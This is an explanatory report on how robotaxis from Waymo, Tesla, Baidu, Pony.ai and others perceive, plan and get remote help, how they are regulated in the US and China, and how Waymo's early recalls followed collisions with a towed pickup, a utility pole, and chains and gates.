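# Robotaxis in American and Chinese cities and their failures with unusual obstacles

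## How a driverless taxi sees the road, plans its path and gets help

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver in the car. The passenger orders it by phone, and it drives itself through ordinary traffic to the destination. Companies run them in many American and Chinese cities. Engineers and regulators call the hardware and software that do all the driving an automated driving system, or ADS.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and robotaxis are level 4. A level 4 system does all of the driving within set limits, without relying on anyone in the car to take over, so when it cannot go on it must reach a safe state by itself. At level 2, the car steers, speeds up and brakes, but a person behind the wheel has to watch the road throughout and correct the system's mistakes. The "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" package that Tesla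 sells to private owners works at this level. If a level 2 system fails to recognise a barrier, the driver is supposed to notice and step in, whereas a robotaxi has only its own software and perhaps some advice from a distant office.

Robotaxis mostly cope well with ordinary traffic but have more trouble with unusual obstacles, which make the road differ from what the map and most past experience would suggest. These obstacles include physical hazards, such as a hole in the road, and temporary closures marked by signs, cones, lights or people, such as a police officer raising a hand. The term excludes cars cutting in and pedestrians at crossings, because driving systems encounter them routinely.

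### One car and one fallen tree limb

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 25 miles an hour down a two-lane city street. A storm has brought down a tree limb across its lane. A city worker has set three cones in front of the limb and is waving traffic around it through the oncoming lane. A human driver would slow down, look at the worker, and cross the centre line.

The robotaxi starts with its sensors, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes their usual roles. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, maps the scene in three dimensions. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust that would block a camera's view. On this street, the lidar shows a low, ragged mass across the lane, and the cameras show that it is leafy and that the things in front of it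 are orange. Radar is less useful for a motionless piece of wood, but it measures how fast an oncoming van is approaching.

Companies fit different numbers of these sensors. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views reaching up to 500 metres. Waymo (2026) also uses microphones to locate sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view. The RT6, a purpose-built robotaxi from the Chinese company Baidu, carries eight lidars, six radars, 12 cameras and 12 short-range ultrasonic sensors, according to Electric Vehicle Web's *We check out the Apollo RT6 autonomous taxi* (2026). Tesla uses cameras without lidar or radar. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles cannot show how camera-only cars would have performed, because its cars also used lidar and radar, although Waymo considers the argument over camera-only cars settled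 by those miles.

Perception software turns the readings into objects, surfaces and signals. A tree limb may not match any category the system recognizes well, but lidar can still show that something fills the space. The system then has to distinguish a limb the car must not hit from a heap of leaves it could drive over. Cones are difficult for a different reason. They take up so little room that a car could steer between them, and the system can't tell from distance measurements alone that they mean the lane is closed.

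The car also has a detailed map that engineers prepared in advance, showing features such as lane edges, the solid centre line and the next junction. Waymo treats the map as one more input, a kind of memory that leaves the onboard computer free to process whatever is new, "such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign". Here the map shows an open lane but the sensors show a blocked one, so the system has to rely on the sensors.

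The system then predicts what everyone else will do. The van may keep coming or slow to let the robotaxi through. A person standing at the edge of a lane might step out, which is ordinarily a reason to wait, but this person is a worker waving the robotaxi on. A system that detects the worker but misses the gesture will treat them as an ordinary pedestrian who might step into the lane.

The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. It could stop behind the cones, pull around the limb once the van has passed, or turn back and take another street. Each option balances safety, traffic law and progress differently. Going around means crossing a line that cars normally may not cross. A planner that never allowed this would wait behind the limb until someone cleared it, but one that allowed it too readily would be dangerous elsewhere. The car repeats all these stages many times a second, because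 a plan that was good when it began to pull out may be a bad one once a cyclist appears behind the van.

### Hand-written rules and learned behaviour

For a long time engineers built these stages as a modular system, in which separate programs each pass their results to the next in a fixed format. A programmer might decide that perception should report a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. The planner never received anything the format left out, and it consisted largely of hand-written rules, to which engineers kept adding exceptions. A major practical advantage of this design is that if the car hits the limb, an engineer can look at what passed between the modules and see whether perception failed to detect the limb or the planner failed to avoid it.

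An end-to-end system, in its purest form, is a single neural network that turns sensor readings into a driving path, or even steering and pedal commands. It learns from examples instead of written rules, and there may be few examples of anything rare, such as a tree limb blocking the road. In an October 2025 post, covered in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, contrasted this design with the separate perception, planning and control modules of most rivals. Tesla once preferred explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but gave them up because, in Elluswamy's words, "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, most drivers have some feel for how long to wait behind a limb before crossing a solid line, but few could write it down.

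The two designs are more alike than their advocates suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and that a system trained this way can still have modules. When engineers train the components separately, they score the perception network on whether it labelled the limb correctly. In end-to-end training, they score the final driving decision, and the error signal travels backward through every component, adjusting each one to improve the next decision. The perception network learns to pass on any information that helps the later components, including information no programmer would have thought to put in the format.

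Waymo's current system combines the approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three networks. The first, the sensor fusion encoder, merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and quickly detects objects. The second is a vision-language model, which handles images and text together and which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. It works more slowly and is meant for scenes where the meaning matters more than the geometry. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the model can signal that the car should go another way. The worker's wave is a similar case. Both networks feed the third, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, showed the same three-part design, with driving actions and predictions about other road users among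 its outputs. The car runs a smaller network that engineers trained to imitate a much larger one, because the large one could not run fast enough on board.

In Waymo's cars, a separate layer checks every path the network proposes and can block one that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" but also says it applies hard constraints from physics and traffic law, so it presumably combines learned and hand-written parts. The company rejects a pure end-to-end network for driverless service, saying that engineers cannot easily see how such a network reaches its decisions.

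Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, has gone further toward the single network. *The Evolution of Pony.ai’s World Model*, which accompanied a product launch in April 2026, describes a network that goes directly from sensor data to driving action. The company rejects putting a language model in between because language is too slow and discards too much of the physical scene. Earlier versions of the network, which put out steering, braking and throttle, drove well but were hard for engineers to interpret. Pony.ai therefore trained the network to produce a structured statement of intent with each action, for example that the car is slowing because a pedestrian looks about to cross. Engineers investigating a failure can then ask whether perception missed the hazard, whether the network detected it but assessed the risk wrongly, or whether the intention was right but the execution poor. A modular system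 lets them ask much the same questions. The answers are only as reliable as the match between the stated intention and the actual cause of the car's action. Pony.ai's assurance that they match is that the network learns to produce the intention and the action together.

Baidu has published less. Baidu Apollo's *Apollo Automotive Robot* describes a large driving model called ADFM that uses cameras and lidar, learns smoother paths from human driving data, and draws on a vision-language model to understand city scenes. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, adds that Baidu rebuilt its robotaxi software around vision-based models. Neither document shows the boundaries between the system's components.

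Perception and prediction are now usually learned, and at these four companies much or all of the planning is too. The remaining hand-written rules mostly check speed and compliance with traffic law and control how the car stops. The public record allows little more precision, because the companies publish diagrams and principles but not a list of these rules. When a car responds wrongly to an obstacle, an outsider often cannot tell whether the fault lies in a learned network or a hand-written rule.

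### Remote assistance

The robotaxi has stopped behind the cones. The worker's gesture is ambiguous, the centre line is solid, and no path scores well. The car sends a request to remote assistance staff, who can answer its questions or suggest a path while it continues to drive itself. Waymo (2024) compared this to phoning a friend. An agent looks at the camera views, sees that the worker is waving the car on, and proposes a path around the limb. The ADS checks the path against current sensor data. If the cyclist is now in the way, the ADS waits or rejects the path.

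The best account of remote help in practice comes from letters that seven companies wrote in February and March 2026, after Senator Edward Markey asked about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless-truck company Aurora, gives an "unusual road closure" as a typical case for human judgment. In its letter, Waymo described tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting paths around obstacles. Its agents respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. For most requests, the car resolves the problem before an agent replies.

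These agents respond too slowly to prevent a collision. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about 11 metres every second. Waymo put the median one-way connection delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, and a car would travel less than three metres in either time. But the agent also has to look at the scene and respond, and the full exchange takes "a matter of seconds". In five seconds, the car would travel 56 metres. It therefore has to slow or stop on its own before the agent helps it get moving again.

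A driverless taxi gets help only if it detects that it has a problem. If its software misclassifies traffic cones as clutter and treats the lane as clear, the car won't request help.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is enough only when few cars need help at once. Motional, another American developer, gave rare figures on obstacles in its reply to the senator. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Motional credits the drop to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. Because these figures are shares of all interactions, outsiders would also need the number of requests per mile to work out how much less often its cars get stuck.

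Companies give their remote workers different amounts of control. At Waymo, Motional and Amazon's Zoox, staff can give advice, but the driving system makes the decisions. According to Tesla's letter, its operators may change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive the car directly, taking control at no more than 2 miles an hour and then moving at up to 10. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder, but by February 2026 had never used it outside training. In China, Baidu and the operator WeRide use true remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

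Critics doubt that advising and driving can be so clearly separated. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a person can count as a driver by supplying even one input the car needs, even without controlling the accelerator. If so, a Waymo car might drop to level 2 for some tens of seconds whenever it asks for help. The companies answer that the ADS still controls the car's motion and can reject the agent's suggestions. This is somewhat persuasive when the agent suggests a path around a tree limb, since the car still steers and watches for cyclists. It is less so when the car relies on the agent to interpret a scene, because if the agent misreads a worker's wave, the car's own checks may find no physical reason not to proceed.

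### The minimal-risk stop

If the car gets no answer, or one that does not help, it makes a minimal-risk stop, which it is designed to do when its software determines that it cannot safely continue. Waymo, Zoox and Motional design their cars to do this without human help, so a car that loses its connection should pull over or hold a safe position. The same fallback covers equipment failures. Pony.ai fits a backup computer that can drive the car to a suitable place if the main one fails, and Baidu Apollo advertises a strategy with six tiers of response but does not describe them.

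"Minimal risk" can mean pulling to the kerb or halting in the middle of a lane. Halting in the lane may be reasonable for a car whose steering has failed, but when a car is merely unsure about three cones, it protects the passenger from a collision while blocking other traffic, possibly including a fire engine. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school argues that the SAE standard should set a minimum requirement for what counts as minimal risk. It suggests that a car that simply pauses in live traffic to await help, where a human driver would not, should arguably be classified as level 3, the level at which a human must be ready to take over.

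### The operating domain

Every robotaxi has an operating domain, called the operational design domain (ODD) in American documents, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it has approval to drive itself. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the driving, and the Public Utilities Commission oversees the carrying of paying passengers. So when Waymo wanted to expand its service in 2025, it sent the commission a filing that included the DMV's approval letter and a statement and map of the operating domain the DMV had approved on 17 March 2025. The DMV added territory in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to a later Waymo map.

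A boundary of this kind can keep cars away from whole classes of difficulty. A company can exclude snow if its cars handle it badly, or freeways if they aren't ready for them. But no approval can exclude the fallen limb in advance, because it is on an approved street at an approved hour and may have come down ten minutes ago. The car itself has to notice that a road inside its domain has become unusable.

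### What a recall means for a robotaxi

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, that a product has a safety defect. For private cars, this usually means a letter asking the owner to visit a dealer, which many owners put off. A robotaxi company controls its whole fleet, so it can send corrected software to every car, sometimes before the public hears of the defect, and the cars may spend little time out of service. The recall figure generally counts every car that ran the faulty software, so a recall of 3,000 robotaxis may concern one flaw that occurred only a few times.

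A company that reports a defect to NHTSA has to describe the defect and the danger it creates, and these filings can be more specific than anything in the company's publicity. One report that Waymo submitted in 2025, and that NHTSA published, gives the date of the software release in which the fault appeared and traces it to a change in how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. The report does not establish whether the prediction method was learned or hand-written.

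A fix can take weeks to write and test. Until it is ready, the company may take other measures, such as keeping its cars off certain roads or out of certain weather, which in effect shrinks their operating domain.

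## The companies that run driverless taxis and the cities they serve

As of December 2026, four companies have robotaxi fleets of a thousand cars or more: Waymo in the United States, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide mainly in China. Tesla's driverless service is growing fast from a small base in Texas, while Amazon's Zoox and Motional run smaller services in the American West. Companies also use the word "robotaxi" for cars with an employee in the front, so a list of cities with robotaxis doesn't reliably show where the driver's seat is empty.

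### Waymo

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. In February it had 3,000. No Waymo employee rides in the cars that serve the public. The company does not publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg made an estimate, which Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduced on 1 September:

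| City | Cars | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 150 |
| Houston | over 50 | 130 |
| San Antonio | dozens | over 155 |
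| Denver | dozens | 155 |

San Francisco and Los Angeles have more than half of these cars. California is also the best-documented part of the service, because operators there report to the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) every quarter. Hubbard (2026) analysed the figures for July to September in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. But July and August were weak, and the quarter's total of 4.08 million rides was 3% below the previous quarter's.

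Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in those three months, 47.9% of them without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into position for new territory, but the data don't show why. Empty cars still meet blocked lanes and may still need help. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times during the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. That rate was unchanged from the previous quarter, so the remote staff's work grows with the distance driven. Hubbard's total doesn't separate unusual obstacles from other reasons for stopping.

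### Thirteen, fourteen or fifteen areas

Reports from the second half of 2026 disagree about how many places Waymo serves. By the end of August the public could ride in eleven of the cities in the table, all but Denver. At the start of September Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives the same total. Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas after the same launches, although the places named in the article also add up to 14.

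Waymo counted 13 "operating areas" in November, according to CNN's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). An operating area is a stretch of service territory, so one area could include two places that a newspaper would list separately, which may fully explain the difference between 13 and 14.

The count of 15 seems to be looser. In mid-August, the Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) used it for the cities to which Waymo was sending driverless cars. Only eleven had public service then, so the figure must include places where the cars ran empty or carried a restricted group of riders. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) later gave a figure of 15 metropolitan areas, probably on a similar basis.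 The better number for someone who wants to order a ride is 13 or 14. These rides currently don't use freeways, because Waymo paused freeway service everywhere in November after California barred its cars from the state's freeways.

### The plan for 20,000 cars

DiMauro reported in October that Waymo intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and will spend part of a recent $5 billion loan on them. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* gives an intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both goals come from unnamed people familiar with the plans, but Waymo itself announced the loan and said that the money would pay for expansion.

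Waymo has never added cars nearly this fast. Between February and October its fleet grew by roughly 1,000, or about 125 cars a month. It would have to add more than 1,100 a month for 14 months to reach 20,000 on time, and double its fleet in about ten weeks to reach 8,000 by the new year. The report is good evidence of Waymo's goals but weaker evidence of the size of its fleet in 2027.

### The end of the Uber partnership

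Waymo takes orders through its own app in most of its cities, but passengers in Austin and Atlanta can get its cars only through Uber. In July an Uber spokesperson confirmed that Waymo plans to launch its own app in both cities in January 2028, ending the exclusive arrangement (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). Uber will then be free to offer other companies' robotaxis there. Waymo's cars will stay on Uber until the contract runs out in May 2028, according to *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

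Waymo's cars left Uber's app in Phoenix in the first half of 2026 after a three-year pilot, according to Popa's *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (2026). Waymo was unhappy with how Uber planned routes and cleaned the cars, and Uber complained of limits on how it could deploy them. In November, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called ordering through Uber a "crapshoot" because riders have no guarantee of getting a Waymo, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026).

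### Tesla

Tesla began its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee inside each car. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced in January 2026 that Tesla was removing the employees, but driverless rides remained rare for months. Electrek's *Tesla seems to say robotaxi launch will be pushed back* (2026) said in April that Tesla was often supervising its "unsupervised" rides from outside the car. Two weeks of observations by Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows these fleets, suggested that the whole Austin service had gone driverless by August, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, also reported this only as a possibility.

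Tesla's service elsewhere is less clear. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists the launch of "unsupervised Robotaxi rides in Dallas and Houston" in April. In its results for the following quarter, Tesla (2026) listed a Robotaxi launch in three Florida cities in July, but did not use the word "unsupervised". On a call with investors that month, the company counted seven American markets, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

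Six of Tesla's seven cities are Austin, Dallas, Houston and three in Florida, and the seventh is presumably the San Francisco Bay Area. Newsio's *Tesla is trying to deceive investors* (2025) reports that Tesla's finance chief acknowledged in October 2025 that the Bay Area cars still had someone in the driver's seat. Whether the Florida cities have driverless service is also in doubt. Tesla's earlier plan had named Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but 凤凰网科技's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026) reports that Musk told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that a driverless service in Miami would start soon, with Las Vegas and Arizona to follow. A cautious list of Tesla's driverless cities therefore includes only the three in Texas.

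Tesla's driverless mileage is still small. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put it at one million miles in September. By the end of that month it was nearly two million, about eight times the total a quarter earlier, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Waymo has driven about a hundred times as far.

Since 3 September the Austin fleet has included the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. If an obstacle traps one, nobody at the scene can get in and drive it away. Musk told the shareholders that Tesla staff drive a stuck Cybercab remotely, like a radio-controlled car, and that it would be dangerous to let everyone on the internet do this. He gave the problem as a reason why sales to private buyers will start slowly. Tesla plans to sell only "a few" in December, and the software that would let owners free a stuck car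 is not ready, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Musk also defended the service's limited territory, saying that Tesla must first confirm that its cars can handle especially dangerous junctions and complicated railway crossings.

### Zoox, Motional and the departure of Cruise

Zoox carries passengers in a vehicle of its own design, which has two rows of seats that face each other and no steering wheel. It began offering free driverless rides around the Las Vegas Strip in September 2025, and that November it started admitting people from a waiting list in San Francisco.

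Motional, which Hyundai backs, offers rides in Las Vegas through Uber. The two companies removed the safety drivers around 2 December 2026, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. The service is so new that it has hardly any driverless record.

Cruise, a General Motors company, was once Waymo's main rival. It lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in late 2024.

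### Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide

Baidu's service, Apollo Go, is the closest in scale to Waymo. In the second quarter of 2026 it covered 28 cities worldwide, about 20 of them in mainland China, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), which draws on Baidu's financial report. Its cars had driven more than 350 million kilometres autonomously, including more than 240 million with no one at the wheel. The driverless distance is about 150 million miles, or three-quarters of Waymo's total.

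Apollo Go's largest driverless zone, in Wuhan, covers 3,000 square kilometres, more than three times Waymo's area in San Francisco. At its busiest, each car there served 20 orders a day. But the whole Wuhan service closed at the start of April 2026, after many of its cars had stopped in the road the night before, and it reopened in August only in outlying districts. Users in the city's economic development zone completed trips without trouble, while users in Caidian district could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. Apollo Go's 28 cities therefore include at least one where service was far from normal. FintecDaily reasonably suggests watching the area open and the share of orders fulfilled instead of the number of cities.

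Baidu also changed its user agreement in August. It now warns passengers that the technology is still being tested and lists network faults, power failures and hacking among the known risks. Passengers accept these risks by ordering a ride.

Pony.ai and WeRide both listed their shares in Hong Kong on 6 November 2025. By the end of that year, Pony.ai was charging for driverless rides in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and WeRide was running driverless cars in Beijing and Guangzhou. Each company's fleet passed 1,000 cars in 2026. Pony.ai also tested in California, but it lost its driverless permit there after a crash in 2021 and has since moved its operations out of the state.

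Newer entrants have struggled. Hello, a Chinese company best known for shared bicycles, started a robotaxi trial in Zhuzhou in August 2025. In November one of its cars failed to stop immediately after a collision, and in December another trapped pedestrians beneath it. Hello suspended the service, and the city could not say when it would resume.

Robotaxi services outside the United States and China are smaller or still in preparation. Baidu, for instance, began testing in London in July 2026 with safety operators aboard, and it plans to carry the public from 2027, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026).

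The table below compares the main services, with the date of each figure in brackets.

| Service | Cities | Fleet | Rides or driverless distance | Sensors | Safety employee aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 14 in the US (Sept 2026) | about 4,000 (Oct 2026) | over 200 million miles (2026); 1.53 million rides in California (Sept 2026) | cameras, lidar, radar | no (late 2026) |
| Tesla | Austin, Dallas, Houston; other markets possibly not driverless (July 2026) | – | nearly 2 million miles (Sept 2026) | cameras | apparently none in Austin (Aug 2026); driver in Bay Area cars (Oct 2025) |
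| Zoox | Las Vegas, San Francisco (Nov 2025) | – | – | cameras, lidar, radar, infrared | no (Nov 2025) |
| Motional | Las Vegas (Dec 2026) | – | – | cameras, lidar, radar | no (Dec 2026) |
| Apollo Go | 28 worldwide (second quarter 2026) | over 1,000 (2026) | over 240 million km (second quarter 2026) | cameras, lidar, radar, ultrasonic | in some places |
| Pony.ai | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen (2025) | over 1,000 (2026) | – | cameras, lidar, radar | none on driverless services (2025) |
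| WeRide | Beijing, Guangzhou (2025) | over 1,000 (2026) | – | cameras, lidar, radar | none on driverless services (2025) |

### Who grants permission in the United States

No federal agency licenses robotaxi services, and the states decide whether a car may drive itself on their roads. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can challenge the certification afterwards. According to 苏, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified a car without a steering wheel, with answers due on 30 October 2026.

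California has the most demanding system. The DMV issues one permit for testing with a driver, another for testing without one, and a third for "deployment". A company needs the deployment permit and the CPUC's approval before it can charge passengers. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 36 companies held the first permit and six had received the second. It describes Waymo as the only driverless company with a deployment permit. In August the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego, but Waymo said it would open the territory gradually.

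The DMV rewrote its rules on 28 April 2026. A company must now drive an ordinary-sized car 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can apply to remove the driver. The new rules also let the DMV impose milder penalties. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking streets in 2023, the department had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. It can now order a company to run fewer cars, shorten its hours or put an employee in the car, and it can bar the cars from particular areas, types of road or weather conditions. Waymo's freeway ban is a restriction of this kind.

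Companies must now also report every case in which a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives or retrieves it. They must say how long the stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. The DMV previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news, so earlier counts of stuck cars in California are probably too low.

Cities in California have little say in whether robotaxi companies get permits. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission to refuse Waymo permission to charge for rides throughout the city, citing emergency calls about stopped cars. The transportation authority could not refuse permission itself.

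Texas and Arizona require less of companies than California does. A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars that carried insurance and a data recorder and could obey traffic law, and it barred cities from adding rules. A 2025 law added a state authorisation, which companies obtain largely by certifying that their cars meet the requirements and by filing a plan for police and fire crews. Arizona likewise relies on a company's written statement that its cars can follow traffic law and reach a minimal-risk stop without human help. Neither state has anything like California's quarterly ride data, so outsiders know much less about the services in Austin and Phoenix than about the one in San Francisco.

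### Who grants permission in China

National ministries set China's policy on driverless taxis. Guidelines that four ministries issued in November 2023 let carmakers and operators run pilots within defined areas of a city. Each city government decides which districts to open and how quickly a company may progress from tests with an employee aboard to driverless tests and then to paid rides. Permission in Guangzhou does not carry over to Shenzhen, so a company that wants to work in twenty cities has to go through the process in each. A freeze on new permits interrupted this process in 2026.

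China's industry ministry published draft national safety requirements for automated driving systems in February 2026, and on 25 August the legislature began considering a revision of the road traffic safety law. Under the proposed revision, a self-driving car could use public roads once it had passed a test of whether it follows traffic rules and its owner had registered it. If the car broke the law while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would take the penalty. A company that blamed something other than the driving system would have to prove it.

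## Gates, chains, poles and a towed truck: Waymo's early recalls

NHTSA usually examines a driving system only after it has hit something. Waymo's early recalls followed collisions with a pickup truck under tow, a utility pole, and a series of chains and gates. None of the collisions injured anyone, but the software failed differently in each case. It predicted the pickup's motion wrongly, underestimated the harm of hitting the pole, and handled thin barriers poorly. Waymo's reports to NHTSA give these dates and counts:

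| Obstacle | Collisions | Waymo updated its cars | Waymo filed the recall | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup under tow | 2, on 11 December 2023 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | February 2024 | 444 |
| Utility pole | 1, on 21 May 2024 | 29 May to 6 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 | 672 |
| Chains, gates and similar barriers | 16, from 4 December 2022 to 11 December 2024 | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 |

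Waymo had repaired every affected car before it filed each recall, so the recalls served mainly as a public record of the defects. Later recalls covered more vehicles because the fleet had grown, not because the defects were more serious.

### The pickup truck under tow

A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, and the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned to one side, so it rolled along at a steady angle. The tow truck was improperly driving straight down the shared center turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

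Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6878*, a copy of a crash report to NHTSA, gives a speed of 23 miles an hour for one of the collisions. The pickup was moving in the same direction, so the impacts were light. Neither Waymo car had a rider.

The system had detected the pickup but predicted its path wrongly. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*. A vehicle normally travels roughly where it points, so its heading helps predict its path, but the pickup's heading was misleading. The software probably expected the pickup to roll out of the lane and clear the space ahead, which would have given the car no reason to brake. Waymo's filing does not give the predicted path or state whether a learned network produced it. A human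 driver would have had an easier time, because people who recognise a tow truck and its load expect them to move together.

Waymo called the arrangement of the trucks "exceptionally rare". The two collisions within minutes are consistent with this, since both involved the same pickup. But they also show a weakness of a fleet with identical software, because when one car misjudges an object, the next car to meet it may well make the same mistake. Outsiders don't know how many other Waymo cars passed the pickup safely that morning.

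Waymo expedited a software update but did not disclose how it changed the predictions. It told NHTSA about the collisions four days after they happened, and discussed them with the agency four more times by 7 February 2024. That day, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file a recall. The filing mistakenly gives the year as 2023, before the collisions. NHTSA dates Waymo's report to 13 February, but the published version is dated 16 February. By then the cars had been running the new software for a month, so the later discussions were probably about whether such a rare and minor failure required a recall.

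### The pole in the alley

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car drove down a Phoenix alley to collect a passenger. Telephone poles stood at street level along the alley, inside yellow lines, according to The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score*. The car hit one as it began to pull over. The waiting passenger heard the crash but did not see it. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7794* puts the car's speed at 8 miles an hour.

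A wooden utility pole is thick, rigid and still, so lidar can detect it fairly easily, and the car's perception system had registered this one. But Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that the system could give such a pole a "low damage score". The filing doesn't define this score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, and for the pole it was much too low. Without such an estimate, a driving system would brake hard for every drifting plastic bag.

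A mistakenly low score could cause a crash only if the pole also stood within the boundaries of the road and in the car's intended path. The map also had to show no "hard road edge" between the pole and the driveable surface, and there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid, such as a parked car.

*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on the Safe Autonomy blog, suggests the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. The fault was exposed when the car pulled over toward a pole that stood where the map showed a safe place to stop. The post also raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The rare combination of conditions explains why the error seldom caused a crash, and perhaps why road tests missed it. It doesn't explain the low score, which engineers could have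 checked by testing the perception system on ordinary poles.

Waymo released new software eight days after the crash to improve the response to poles and similar permanent objects. It also added hard edges near these objects to the map. Waymo said this ensured that the map met its own specifications, so the map of the alley had evidently fallen short of them. The score came from perception, but it is unclear from the filing whether a learned network calculated it.

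The Drive reported that the software fix gave telephone poles a higher damage score. Waymo's description is less specific. The Drive also reported that engineers installed the update at the company's shop instead of sending it over the air.

### Chains and gates

The barrier recall concerned a problem that had persisted for about two years. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions with chains or gates that NHTSA had identified between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told the agency about nine more that occurred between 28 February and 11 December 2024. By the time of the recall, Waymo had more than 1,500 cars and was providing over 250,000 paid rides a week, according to Carrier Management (2025). The recall covered only 1,212 cars, presumably because some of the fleet had been added after the repair.

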